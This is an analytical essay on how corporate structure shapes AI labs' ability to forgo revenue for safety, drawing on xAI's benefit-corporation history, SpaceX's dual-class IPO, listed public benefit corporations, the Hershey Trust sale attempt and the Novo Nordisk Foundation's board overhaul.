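By August 2026 even the informal separation was in doubt. Several engineers told Fortune (*Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, 2026) that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California. They feared that losing Hassabis in a reshuffle meant the end of the longstanding firewall between the laboratory and its parent. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said that DeepMind kept its research autonomy. At the time, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked Google's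 best released model behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Meta. This gave Google another reason to want quick results from DeepMind.

### xAI's fourteen months as a benefit corporation

Musk started xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reports that its stated purpose was to have "a material positive impact on society and the environment". That wording comes almost unchanged from the definition of general public benefit in the Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B*. Every benefit corporation in the state must have that purpose, so xAI had made no specific promise about AI.

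The duties Nevada places on directors resemble Delaware's. Directors must consider interests besides shareholders', but they don't have to put any of them first unless the company has said it will. xAI's board could therefore have either delayed a dangerous model or released it.

Nevada's reporting rule is stricter than Delaware's. A Nevada benefit corporation must send every shareholder an annual report on what public benefit it pursued and how much it achieved, and explain how it chose an independent standard for measuring this. The company's own board prepares the report, and only the standard has to come from an independent organisation, so The Decoder overstates the requirement when it describes the process as an assessment by an outsider.

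Nevada also makes it formally harder than Delaware does to stop being a benefit corporation. It requires two-thirds of the votes in every class of shares, including classes that normally have no vote, while Delaware has required only a majority since 2020. Unless Musk held two-thirds of each class, he needed other investors to agree, and people who had bought shares in a fast-growing AI company had little financial reason to defend a reporting duty. Shareholders who oppose becoming a benefit corporation can make the company buy their shares at market value, but the section on ending that status gives no such right to those who want to keep it.

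Sacra's *xAI Ends Public Benefit Status* reports that, according to Nevada records, xAI had removed the public benefit language from its charter by 9 May 2024. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its founding mission. xAI did not publicise the change, and a year later Fortune (2025) still listed it among the AI companies that had chosen public benefit status. Journalists reported the change in August 2025, based on the state filing, which had been publicly available all along.

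When xAI dropped its public benefit status, it no longer had to produce a yearly report, and its directors no longer had to consider other interests. Shareholders lost the right to sue if the company ignored its public benefit. They also lost the two-thirds vote on any merger that would end the status, which might have mattered when xAI later combined with two of Musk's other companies. Sacra calls the status one of the few formal legal checks on xAI, but it was a weak one and lasted barely long enough for one yearly report.

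At the OpenAI trial in 2026, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk. Musk answered that it "creates some safety risk" and agreed that xAI had that risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. He said he objected to turning a nonprofit into a for-profit company, which xAI had never done. The jury took less than two hours to reject his case, Time (2026) reports.

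### Musk's control of SpaceX

xAI acquired the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of its prospectus, describes both as deals between companies under common control. Musk controlled the buyer and the seller each time.

SpaceX is a Texas corporation. The public can buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each, while Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board. Musk owned 93.6% of Class B and 12.3% of Class A before the IPO, according to investingLive's *SpaceX files for Nasdaq IPO with Musk retaining 85.1% voting control* (2026). Afterwards he held about 82.4% of all votes, enough to elect the remaining directors too. No trust or foundation holds a share that elects directors, so beyond what the law or customers demand, the company's restraint on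 AI safety depends on Musk.

Musk's voting power still depends somewhat on how much he owns. If one person owns a fraction $e$ of a company, all in ten-vote shares, and everyone else has one vote per share, that person casts $10e/(1+9e)$ of the votes, which is a majority if $e$ is above one-eleventh, or about 9%. Anthropic's founders would keep their 50.1% of the general votes with a far smaller stake. But Musk can elect most of SpaceX's directors while he holds most of the Class B votes, even if he no longer has a majority of all votes.

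If xAI were the hypothetical laboratory, Musk could order six more months of tests and let SpaceX lose the $1 billion. He could also cancel the model for reasons unrelated to safety, or release it immediately against the advice of every safety researcher. Shareholders couldn't vote him out for any of these decisions, because only Musk has the power to remove himself, according to To Vima's *SpaceX IPO is designed to keep Musk in absolute control*.

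Founder control therefore allows a company to forgo revenue but gives it no reason to do so. Musk has a stronger financial incentive to keep revenue than Anthropic's founders do. He is expected to own 42.5% of SpaceX's equity, according to To Vima, so he would bear about $425 million of a $1 billion loss. Anthropic's seven founders together own roughly a tenth of their company and would bear about $100 million of a loss that size.

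### What SpaceX's shareholders gave up

Shareholders also have trouble suing. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer* (2026) describes rules that limit where they can bring claims, send many disputes to arbitration, and rule out class actions and jury trials. According to the prospectus, these terms may raise the cost of a claim, limit the remedies, and discourage people from suing the company or its directors.

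SpaceX has also adopted a Texas rule that lets shareholders sue on the company's behalf only if they own at least 3% of it, a stake worth about $53 billion at the offer price. A shareholder in a listed Delaware PBC needs only $2 million of shares to sue over the balancing duty. Such a suit would probably fail, but the directors would at least have to explain in court how they had weighed safety.

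Large investors objected before the listing. The Council of Institutional Investors (2026) wrote to SpaceX on 9 June that buyers of Class A shares would have "little or no voice" in its governance, even as their economic stake grew. Fortune (2026) covered another letter, in which fund overseers complained that Musk would be chairman, chief executive and chief technology officer of a company exempt from having a majority of independent directors. They also objected to binding arbitration, which they believed no major American company had ever imposed in a public offering.

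The sale went ahead despite the objections. Avcioglu (2026), in *SpaceX shares jump over 11% in Nasdaq debut after record $75B IPO*, reports that investors ordered about four times as many shares as were on offer. SpaceX raised $75 billion at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion, and later sales to the underwriters brought the total to $86 billion.

### The first weeks of trading

SpaceX's shares rose quickly and then lost most of the gain, according to figures from the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX stock returns to Earth after record IPO* (2026) and, for July, ABC Money's *SpaceX IPO Share Price Delivers Early Gains on a Stretched Valuation* (2026):

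| Date in 2026 | Event | Price per share | Change from offer price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Offer price | $135 | – |
| 12 June | First trade | $150 | +11% |
| 12 June | First close | $160.95 | +19% |
| Mid-June | High | $225.64 | +67% |
| 23 June | Close | $156.11 | +16% |
| July | Price when ABC Money wrote | $157 | +16% |

SpaceX's shares fell 16% on 22 June, the last day of a three-day slide that erased about $600 billion of market value. Analysts told the Los Angeles Times that investors were probably uneasy about spending and debt. The company had just agreed to buy Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, for $60 billion, and was preparing to borrow $20 billion. It issued $25 billion of bonds on 26 June.

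Governance may have played a part in the fall. Investors had known about Musk's voting power from the start, but they were now learning how he would use it, and they couldn't stop a purchase they thought too expensive. That discount would be for one man's discretion over spending, so it doesn't show how much investors would mark down a company for having a mission.

### Why SpaceX's price can't show the cost of a mission

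Ideally, we would measure what the Trust costs Anthropic's shareholders by comparing Anthropic with a company that differs only in having no such trust. SpaceX is not a close match, because its profits come from businesses other than AI. ABC Money reports that in 2025 its satellite internet business, mainly Starlink, made $7.2 billion in adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit before interest, tax, depreciation and certain other costs. By the same measure, the rocket business made $0.7 billion and the AI business, which includes X, lost $1.2 billion.

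Investors were paying for all of this, along with Musk's plan to put data centres in orbit. ABC Money puts SpaceX's value at about 64 times its expected sales, while Tunguz put Anthropic's at 17 times in the spring. Starlink's growth and hopes for Starship, the company's next rocket, are much more likely reasons for the gap than Anthropic's structure. Attributing the whole gap to that structure would imply a governance discount of 73%, which nobody following Anthropic has suggested.

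Even if an independent safety board lowered SpaceX's value, the effect would be hard to see in its share price. If AI made up a third of SpaceX's value and the board lowered the value of that third by 16.7%, as in the permanent-loss example, the whole company's value would fall by 5.6%, or about $7.50 a share at the offer price. SpaceX's shares fell by far more than that on 22 June.

SpaceX's shares probably also trade at a discount because of Musk's control and the limits on lawsuits, in which case comparing SpaceX with Anthropic would understate how much the Trust lowers Anthropic's valuation. SpaceX also leases computing power to Anthropic, so a long pause at Anthropic could eventually reduce SpaceX's revenue and lower both share prices.

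Alphabet is no better for this purpose, since DeepMind has no share price of its own and Google's advertising business dominates its parent's value.

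## Public benefit corporations already on the stock market

Listed PBCs are legally much closer to Anthropic than SpaceX or Alphabet are, because their directors have the same duty to balance profit against other interests. But they are much smaller than Anthropic. The Information reported in August 2026 that the next largest PBC, the software company Veeva Systems, was worth $40 billion, which is less than 3% of Anthropic's value at its offer price.

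Laureate Education, which runs for-profit universities, became the first listed public benefit corporation (PBC) in February 2017, and no other followed until 2020. In *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, Dammann (2024) searched the US securities regulator's records and found 19 by the end of 2023, excluding one shell company. Ten of them became listed PBCs in 2021. Until then, people had assumed that stock market investors would shun such companies, according to ImpactAlpha's *A stock market test for stakeholder capitalism*.

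### Veeva's vote to convert

Veeva, which sells cloud software to drug companies and other life-science businesses, went public in 2013. On 13 January 2021, its shareholders voted to turn it into a PBC, which no listed company had done before. Veeva (2021) announced that 99% of voting shareholders had supported the change, including the vast majority of its largest shareholders.

The law firm Cooley (2021) called the result stunning but pointed out that Veeva had two classes of shares. About 136 million Class A shares carried one vote each, and about 15 million Class B shares carried ten. Class B therefore had about 150 million of the 286 million votes, or 52%. A simple majority was enough by then, so the Class B holders could have approved the conversion alone.

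They can't explain the 99% approval, though. If every share voted and all the opposition came from Class A, opponents held about 2.9 million shares, or 2% of that class, so few ordinary investors objected.

Veeva's charter names two public benefits: making the industries it serves more productive, and creating high-quality jobs where it operates. Veeva sells software to drug makers, so it achieves the first whenever it sells them something useful. ImpactAlpha reports that Veeva's general counsel saw no financial trade-off in converting to a public benefit corporation. The charter also mentions the company's guiding principle, "do the right thing". In *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation*, Fisch and Solomon (2021) doubt that this principle is legally enforceable.

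So the vote is good evidence that investors will let directors consider other interests when they expect it to cost them nothing. Investors might have voted quite differently if Veeva had asked for permission to withdraw its main product for six months.

### Veeva's share price since the vote

There seems to be no published event study of Veeva's conversion, or of PBC conversions in general. The day of the vote would be a poor event to study anyway, because the Class B holders' majority made the outcome nearly certain in advance.

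Even with the right date, one company is not enough. Suppose a share typically moves 2.5% a day for reasons unrelated to the market (an invented figure). A single day's return could then reveal an effect only if it was larger than about 5%, which for Veeva meant roughly $2 billion. Averaging over more conversions would help, but an average effect of 1% would need about 24 of them to stand out from the noise. Dammann found three companies that became PBCs while already listed, and one of those did so by becoming a subsidiary of another listed PBC. (The biotechnology company United Therapeutics also converted in 2021, with advice from Wilson Sonsini, which had advised Veeva.)

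Veeva's longer record looks bad at first sight. ImpactAlpha wrote in June 2021 that the shares had risen 14-fold since the 2013 listing, mostly before the conversion. The offer price was $20, so that means about $280 a share, or $42 billion for the 151 million shares. Five years later the company was worth $40 billion. To return 10% a year, it would have had to be worth about $68 billion.

PBC status is unlikely to have caused that whole shortfall, because that would mean a governance discount of about 40% for a company whose stated benefit is to make its customers more productive. Software shares were very expensive in early 2021, and many fell a long way when interest rates rose. A fairer test would compare Veeva with similar software companies over the same years. Veeva's investors earned almost nothing for five years, but they apparently didn't blame its PBC status enough to get rid of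 it.

### Companies that were PBCs before they listed

Most listed PBCs had the status before they sold shares to the public, including the six best known:

| Company | Business | Listed | How it listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laureate Education | For-profit universities | 2017 | Public offering |
| Lemonade | Online insurance | 2020 | Public offering |
| Vital Farms | Eggs and butter from pasture-raised hens and cows | 2020 | Public offering |
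| Coursera | Online courses | 2021 | Public offering |
| Warby Parker | Glasses | 2021 | Direct listing, with no new shares sold |
| Allbirds | Shoes made from natural materials | 2021 | Public offering |

Coursera became a public benefit corporation in 2021, shortly before its initial public offering. Allbirds converted in 2016, a year after its founding, and later raised $78 million from venture capitalists.

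Lemonade did the most to dispel the fear that PBC status would deter investors. Its shares closed 139% above the offer price on their first day, the best debut of 2020 to that point, but by the end of 2022 they were worth less than half the offer price. Allbirds shares fell more than 90% below their offer price within two years of the company going public.

PBC status probably had little to do with either the rise or the fall. Investors in 2020 and 2021 paid high prices for almost any fast-growing company, and when interest rates rose they sold the unprofitable ones. The Nasdaq index fell by about a third in 2022. Dammann cites a count of 1,035 US offerings in 2021 and 154 in 2023. A typical listed PBC therefore joined the market near the top, so comparing its return since then with an ordinary share index mostly measures bad timing. Five of Dammann's 19 companies also listed by merging with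 a shell company that had raised cash to buy a business, a route that generally gave investors poor returns whatever the legal form.

Three companies in Dammann's yearly count had ended their registration with the securities regulator by the end of 2023. Companies usually do this because they have been bought or have failed, so these departures don't mean that shareholders voted to drop a public benefit.

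Lemonade is also one of the few listed PBCs whose good works have a publicly known cost. It keeps a fixed share of each premium, pays claims from the rest, and gives some of the remainder to charities that its customers choose. Fisch and Solomon report that it donated $631,000 in 2019, about 1% of its revenue, and more than $1 million in 2020. Lemonade had never made a profit, and they wondered how long shareholders would tolerate the donations if the losses continued. But the programme also attracts customers, so part of the 1% is in effect a marketing expense.

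### Etsy and the difference between a certificate and a charter

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, was never a PBC, though people often describe it as one that gave in to investors. When it listed in 2015, it was a certified B Corp, a label the nonprofit B Lab gives to companies that meet its social and environmental standards.

A B Corp certificate is a private label, much like a fair-trade mark, which a company pays B Lab to use and can drop at any time without asking its shareholders. PBC status is part of the company's charter, so it changes the directors' legal duties and takes a shareholder vote to remove, but nobody has to check how the company behaves. A company can have either without the other. They are easy to confuse because B Lab also campaigned for the laws that created benefit corporations. It also required many Delaware companies that used its mark to become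 PBCs, as the law firm Morrison & Foerster explained in 2020.

Etsy had said it intended to become a PBC. In the third quarter of 2016 it lost $2.5 million on revenue of $88 million, and investors were growing dissatisfied. Fisch and Solomon recount that an activist fund, Black-and-White Capital, bought shares, the board replaced the chief executive, and the company laid off 8% of its staff. Private equity firms also invested and pressed for better financial results. Etsy then gave up its certificate and its plan to become a PBC. The law at the time required two-thirds of shareholder votes to convert, and shareholders had just demanded more profit.

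Fisch and Solomon call this "real evidence" that market forces can take over a PBC. The evidence is indirect because Etsy's directors never had a PBC's legal permission to balance profit against other aims. But that permission probably would not have kept the chief executive in the job, because Etsy's investors elected the board and would have elected it the same way after converting to a PBC.

### How well listed companies protect the status

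Fisch and Solomon compare shareholders' rights one by one in an ordinary Delaware corporation and a PBC. The rights are almost identical, except that PBC shareholders also have the right to enforce the public benefit.

Fisch and Solomon also read the charters of 14 PBCs, the four then listed and the ten largest backed by venture capital. Only one, a private student lender, had a purpose that an outsider could measure, which was to lend to students from low-income backgrounds. Lemonade's purpose is to use technology and social impact to become "the world's most loved insurance company", and Fisch and Solomon ask whose love the company is seeking. If nobody can say whether a company has met its purpose, investors and courts can't tell when directors are sacrificing profit for it.

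A charter can make up for some of this, and Dammann checked whether listed PBCs' charters do. He compared 17 of the 19 with ordinary companies, matching each to 20 that were also incorporated in Delaware, had been listed for equally long and had similar total assets. (He lacked financial data for the other two.)

Only four of the 19 charters require more than a simple majority to change the public benefit or drop PBC status. Thirteen of the others require a supermajority for other changes, so their lawyers knew how to write such a clause but did not apply it to these two. Nine of the 19 give some shares extra votes, which protects the mission as long as the founders care about it. Eleven have extra-vote shares, a supermajority rule for changing the public benefit or dropping PBC status, or both. No charter makes it easier for shareholders to sue over the public benefit.

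Dammann counted six defences that shield directors from investors in general, such as staggered elections. The PBCs had an average of 5.06 of them, and the matched ordinary companies had 5.00. Companies whose law firms had more experience with PBCs were more likely to strengthen the commitment, so he suspects that weak charters partly reflect inexperience. Another explanation is that founders wanted the PBC label but didn't want to be bound by it.

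Most listed PBCs have little beyond the permission that the law gives them. Anthropic and OpenAI are unusual in letting someone other than investors or founders choose most of their directors.

### What investors pay for the status

Research on private funding is more advanced than research on share prices. Morrison & Foerster cites a count of 295 PBCs that raised a combined $2.5 billion of venture capital between 2013 and 2019. This shows that some investors will fund PBCs, but not that PBCs can raise money as easily as other companies.

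In *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy*, Chen and Mezzanotti (2026) compare PBCs with other start-ups. They identified every Delaware PBC registered by the end of 2024, more than 6,000, and matched the records with venture capital data. Among start-ups founded between 2013 and 2021, 11.2% of PBCs raised venture capital within three years, compared with 5.6% of the others. The gap shrinks to 2.9 percentage points when they exclude companies that converted later and control for founding year, but it is still large. Venture investors' PBC investments were at least as likely to end in a stock market listing as the same investors' other investments.

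Chen and Mezzanotti tested whether investors dislike the PBC form but fund these companies anyway because the best start-ups happen to choose it. Of 372 companies that had both converted to PBC status and raised venture capital, nearly 80% converted in the same quarter as their first venture investment or later, when the investors could normally have blocked it. So the investors evidently didn't object to the conversion.

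Chen and Mezzanotti think PBCs attract investment mainly because some investors care about the mission, rather than because they expect higher profits. Venture firms became 13 percentage points more likely to back a PBC in a given year after launching a fund with social aims. More than 20 states have restricted public pension funds from considering anything except financial returns. After a state did this, the PBC share of venture deals there fell by 0.9 percentage points, from an average of 1.2%. If PBCs were simply better businesses, requiring funds to consider only returns should not have reduced investment in them.

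This implies that a share-price discount can come and go with the mix of investors. When enough buyers value the mission, they may pay full price for a company that expects to earn slightly less. A stock exchange may have too few of these buyers. Fisch and Solomon argue that the marginal shareholder, the one just willing to hold the share at today's price, sets the price and mostly cares about earnings.

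Pomerantz, a law firm that represents shareholders, is more optimistic in *Shareholder Interests Appear to Remain Front and Center in Public Benefit Corporations*. It argues that if a PBC's board turned down a high takeover bid to protect its public benefit, its shareholders would most likely have wanted it to. That may be true of people who bought the shares for the mission, but it is less convincing for a company in a major index, because many of its shareholders never chose to invest in it specifically.

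Dammann's matched sample offers the most direct comparison of value for listed companies. He measures value with Tobin's q, roughly a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets. The PBCs averaged 3.87, which was 22% higher than the ordinary companies' 3.17, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A sample of 17 companies is too small to rule out a large discount or premium. If q varied between companies with a standard deviation of 3 (again an invented figure), the data would be consistent with anything from a discount of about a quarter to a premium of about two-thirds. The 16.7% discount from the permanent-loss example is well within that range. Dammann also didn't match companies by industry, so an online insurer's counterpart could be a drug developer or a bank.

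One company can skew the average of such a small group. The PBCs' average market value was about $4.3 billion, against $2.4 billion for the matched ordinary companies. If Veeva made up $40 billion of the PBCs' total, the other 16 averaged about $2 billion, below the ordinary companies' average.

Larger samples exist only for looser commitments. Glambosky and Jory (2023), in *Stock market response to the statement on the purpose of a corporation*, studied 163 listed companies whose chief executives signed a pledge in August 2019 to serve employees, customers and communities as well as shareholders. The companies' share prices reacted positively in the days around the pledge's release. But the pledge changed no charter and was not binding, so investors may have seen it as free publicity. All 163 companies also signed on the same date, so any other news that week that favoured large companies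 would have lifted their share prices together, which makes the sample closer to one event than to 163 separate ones.

The evidence on certification is less favorable. *Signaling Authentic Corporate Social Responsibility and Financial Performance* (Arikan and Tosun, 2023) compared certified B Corps in the UK with uncertified companies between 2006 and 2019. After certification, private companies' return on assets fell relative to that of uncertified companies. Return on assets measures profit, not what investors would pay, and meeting B Lab's certification standards may cost more than adding a sentence to a charter.

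All these comparisons have selection bias, because companies choose whether to become PBCs. A company whose mission and profits align, like Veeva, gives up little by converting. A company that expects its share price to fall if it converts stays an ordinary corporation, so it never appears in the sample. The measured discount is therefore probably smaller than the one a typical company would see if it had to convert.

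### Why a small discount says little about an AI company

There is no well-known case of a listed PBC giving up a large part of its revenue for its stated benefit, or of a court ruling against a listed PBC's directors for how they balanced competing interests.

The lack of lawsuits is unsurprising. Dammann notes that a shareholder who thinks the company neglects its public benefit has usually lost no money and so has no damages to claim. Large funds could easily meet the $2 million threshold, but Fisch and Solomon point out that these funds have duties to their own investors, which makes them unlikely to bring a suit that would reduce profits. Shareholders who think the directors have sacrificed too much profit do have a financial reason to sue, but they face the same legal test, which is lenient toward directors, and so far they have had few sacrifices to challenge.

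This leaves investors with almost no experience of the event they would need to price. The discount, $xh/(r+h)$, is proportional to $x$, the share of cash flow at risk. Suppose investors in a listed PBC see a 5% chance each year that its directors will permanently give up 2% of its cash flow. With $r$ at 10%, the discount is about 0.7%. For a company worth $40 billion, that is less than $300 million, and Veeva's market value can change by that much in a morning. An AI company's directors could give up half its cash flow by withdrawing its main model, as in the permanent-loss example, where the discount was 16.7%.

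Researchers could therefore study listed PBCs for another decade, find an average discount of 1%, and still learn very little about Anthropic. They couldn't just multiply the result by 25, because $h$ would also be different. Staff at an insurer or a shoe company rarely think that one of its products might be catastrophic, and the company's investors or founders choose the directors who would have to withdraw such a product.

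## Hershey and Novo Nordisk: listed companies controlled by a trust or foundation

A charitable trust holds most of the votes at Hershey, the American chocolate maker, and a foundation holds most of the votes at Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy. Neither company is a benefit corporation. Because both have long trading histories, there is a record of how investors reacted when the trust or foundation tried to give up its power or used it.

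### How the Hershey Trust controls Hershey

Milton Hershey and his wife founded a boarding school for orphans in 1909. In 1918 he gave the trust that funds the school nearly everything he owned, including his shares in the chocolate company. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) describes the arrangement in 2005. The Hershey Trust was worth $8.8 billion, more than half of it in Hershey shares, and the school had about 1,700 students from poor families. The trust owned 31% of the company but cast 79% of the votes, because Hershey has two classes of shares. The trust's trustees choose their own successors.

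The trust's dependence on Hershey dividends made the company's managers cautious. When demand for chocolate boomed after the Second World War, Milton Hershey's successor worried that a swing in cocoa prices could hurt the school. He rationed the company's products, added no factory capacity and built silos for an enormous reserve of cocoa beans. The trust-controlled company clearly gave up revenue, but it did so to protect the trust's income. Klick and Sitkoff think these decisions partly explain why Hershey never became as international as Mars, Nestlé or Cadbury.

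### The failed sale of 2002

By 2002 the trustees wanted to spread their investments. The collapse of technology shares and the Enron scandal had shown them the risk of depending on one company, and in December 2001 the office of Pennsylvania's attorney general, which supervises charitable trusts, had reportedly urged them to diversify. On 25 July 2002 the Wall Street Journal reported that they planned to sell their controlling stake in Hershey. The company's shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30 that day.

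Residents of Hershey feared that a buyer would close factories, and they organised a campaign called "Derail the Sale". The attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, also opposed the sale, and in August he asked the local court to block it. A former Hershey chief executive testified that a buyer would probably cut jobs and might start with the oldest factory. The trustees answered that their duty was to the school, and that the trust's founding deed did not mention the town's economy.

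The judge temporarily blocked the sale on 4 September, although lawyers expected a higher court to overrule him. The chewing-gum maker Wrigley still offered $12.5 billion, or about $89 a share, and promised to keep the local factories open. Nestlé and Cadbury jointly offered about $75 a share. On 17 September, after ten hours of argument, the trustees voted ten to seven to reject every bid. Hershey's shares fell from $73.81 to $65.00 the next day.

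Ten trustees soon left, including all seven who had voted to continue with the sale. Pennsylvania also changed its law to require trustees of a charity to consider how their investment decisions affect the community. Before selling control of a listed company that the founder gave them, they must also notify the attorney general and, if he objects, prove that the sale is necessary. In 2016 Hershey's board rejected a $23 billion bid from the food company Mondelez.

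The OpenAI Foundation also answers to attorneys general, and critics mostly fear that these officials will do too little. Fisher intervened heavily, but to benefit a town that the trust deed didn't name as a beneficiary. A public enforcer can evidently push a trust or foundation away from its stated purpose as well as towards it, especially before an election.

### What Klick and Sitkoff measured

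Klick and Sitkoff ran an event study, using the 100 trading days before the news to estimate how Hershey's shares normally moved with the S&P 500 index. These are the results for the main dates, with the closing prices:

| Date in 2002 | Event | Closing price | Return not explained by the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July | Newspaper reports the planned sale | $78.30 | +25.5% |
| 4 September | Judge blocks the sale | $72.51 | −4.7% |
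| 5 September | Trustees appeal | $74.30 | +3.0% |
| 18 September | First trading day after the trustees give up | $65.00 | −11.8% |

An event study usually needs more than one company, as Veeva's conversion illustrated, but the July jump in Hershey's shares was large enough to study on its own. The shares typically moved about 1.2% a day for reasons unrelated to the market, and the jump was 21 times that.

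To check whether chance could explain the results, Klick and Sitkoff ran the same calculation on 600 randomly chosen days in the surrounding years. The share-price moves on the July and September announcements remained far outside the normal range, but the fall on the day of the court order became less convincing, with a 9% probability of arising by chance. Shares in three other food companies also made unusual gains on 25 July, so something else may have lifted the industry that day. Allowing for this lowers Hershey's gain from 25.5% to 22.6%.

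They conclude that the company was worth $2.7 billion more on the open market than under the trustees, and that the trust itself lost roughly $850 million. Both figures look somewhat high. The $850 million is 25.5% of the $3.34 billion that the trust's Hershey shares were worth on 31 July, after the price had jumped. Taking 25.5% of the value before the jump gives about $680 million for the trust and $2.2 billion for all shareholders. Expressed as a governance discount, the July price change means that investors valued Hershey about 20% less under the trust than with a sale in prospect.

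Klick and Sitkoff attribute the gap to agency costs, the losses that arise when people manage assets for somebody else and have little reason to do it well. The trustees had enough votes to make Hershey's managers run the company more profitably, but apparently did not do so. Ordinary shareholders could not replace the trustees, and no bidder could buy the company without the trustees' consent.

Klick and Sitkoff acknowledge that their study cannot separate the effect of poor supervision by the trustees on Hershey's share price from the effect of a possible takeover. Shares in almost any company jump when it goes up for sale, because buyers pay extra for control. If shares in a similar company with no controlling shareholder would have risen by 15% on such news (an invented figure), only the rest of Hershey's rise would reflect the trust's control, and the discount would be about 8% instead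 of 20%.

On the other hand, the price changes capture only part of what was at stake, because investors never thought the sale was certain. If they expected $89 a share with a sale and $65 without one, the price of $73.81 on 17 September implied a 37% chance of a sale. If they had been certain of it, the share price would have fallen 27% instead of 12% when the trustees decided not to sell.

Klick and Sitkoff go further and treat the lost share value as a loss to society. The share price alone doesn't show that, because part of shareholders' gain from a sale might have come at the expense of workers who lost their jobs or a buyer who overpaid. Klick and Sitkoff put the trust's $850 million loss at roughly $62,000 per Hershey worker, which at least suggests that there were cheaper ways to protect the workers.

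### How the Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced the board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) reports that it owns more than 25% of Novo Nordisk's shares through its investment company, Novo Holdings, and holds more than 70% of the votes. It is an enterprise foundation, a Danish form that lets a nonprofit own and control businesses. Fried and Reiter list the foundation's four objectives. The first is to provide a stable basis for the commercial and research activities of Novo Nordisk and related companies. The others are to support medical research, diabetes research in Danish hospitals, and scientific, humanitarian and social causes.

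Novo Nordisk pioneered the new weight-loss drugs and briefly became the most valuable company in Europe. It then lost market share to its American rival Eli Lilly. It couldn't make enough Wegovy at first, and copies of the drug sold widely in the United States. Mike Doustdar became chief executive in August 2025 and planned to cut 11% of the workforce.

The foundation also wanted to change the board. The directors offered to add some new skills while keeping much of the existing membership, but the foundation wanted a larger change immediately. Hipwell and Parker (2025), in *Novo chairman to step down in board rift over pace of change*, report that the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, described the disagreement as one of "speed and scope". He said the board had been too slow to recognise how the American market was changing.

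The board could not outvote the foundation, which controlled most of the votes. The directors said they had called a shareholder meeting after considering that control (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2025). The meeting took place on 14 November, 24 days after the announcement. Chair Helge Lund, the vice chair and five other directors stepped down (Novo Nordisk, 2025), and Sørensen became chair. Only the head of Novo Holdings and four employee-elected directors stayed.

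Sørensen had run Novo Nordisk from 2000 to 2016, and the Deccan Herald reports that the company did not class him as independent. The foundation said he would serve for two to three years, help the new management restore growth, and find a successor.

Novo Nordisk's shares fell 2.4% on the day of the announcement. They had already lost 56% in 12 months, so the fall is weak evidence of how investors viewed the news, particularly as it isn't adjusted for the market's movement that day. The news was also mixed, because investors learned both that the board and its controlling shareholder had fallen out and that changes would come sooner. They already knew that the foundation held the votes, so the only surprise was how forcefully it used them.

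Minority shareholders had little say in the change because they cast less than 30% of the votes, despite owning up to three-quarters of the company. Hipwell and Parker quote one of them, Lars Hytting of the investment firm ArthaScope, who said the change felt like "a clean sweep" and that he couldn't recall anything on this scale in nearly 20 years. He was surprised by how abrupt it was, but that doesn't mean he thought it would hurt the company.

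To speed up the company's recovery, the foundation overrode a board that wanted continuity. A mission body with most of the votes can evidently act very quickly. An activist investor without a majority might have needed several years to replace seven directors, but might also have started earlier. Fried and Reiter point out that the foundation's control makes campaigns by outside investors nearly impossible. The foundation, which Sørensen had chaired since 2018, had the power to change the board throughout the period when, by his account, the board was too slow.

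### How foundation-owned companies perform

Foundations control many Danish companies, including Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. The economist Steen Thomsen has studied these companies for more than two decades. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004), which he wrote with Caspar Rose, found that foundation-owned companies listed in Copenhagen did no worse than others on profitability or market value. Under standard theory they should have done badly, because nobody in charge gets rich from higher profits and nobody can take the company over.

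*Industrial Foundations as Long-term Owners* (Thomsen et al., 2018) found that foundation-owned companies borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer. The longer survival is less impressive than it sounds, because companies often disappear when somebody buys them, and a foundation can refuse to sell. Founders also tend to leave a foundation a company that is already successful, so these companies probably started out stronger than average. The findings still make it hard to argue that control by a nonprofit body always lowers a company's value by a fifth.

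Henry Hansmann and Thomsen found in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021) that foundation-owned companies did better when there was more distance between the foundation and the business, for example when different people sat on the two boards. A more distant foundation board has to judge the company by its results, much as an outside owner would, and is less likely to become attached to the managers' plans.

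Hershey fits this pattern fairly well, since its trustees were closely involved in the school and the town. Novo Nordisk moved in the other direction in 2025, when the foundation's chair also became the company's chair, although he gave up chairing Novo Holdings and intended to chair the company only briefly. At OpenAI, the two boards have overlapped heavily since the 2025 restructuring. Anthropic's trustees keep more distance, because they elect directors but do not serve on the board. The Danish evidence concerns profitability, though, and the distance that helps a foundation judge profits may leave it knowing too little to tell whether a model is dangerous.

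### Votes without a matching stake

Hershey and Novo Nordisk both separate votes from ownership, but so do hundreds of companies that have no foundation or trust, so research on these dual-class companies covers a far larger sample. For *Extreme Governance* (2010), Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick assembled a comprehensive list of American dual-class companies and found that a company's value tends to rise with the share of its cash flow that insiders own and to fall with the share of votes they hold. Insiders with a large stake lose money when the company does badly, whereas those with many votes and a small stake can keep their jobs, pay themselves well or pursue pet projects while other shareholders bear most of the cost.

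The direction of causation is uncertain, because founders with unusual companies may be the ones who insist on extra votes. Gompers and his colleagues tried to account for this with characteristics that predict whether a company has two share classes but should not directly affect its value. Their estimates stayed about the same size but became less statistically reliable.

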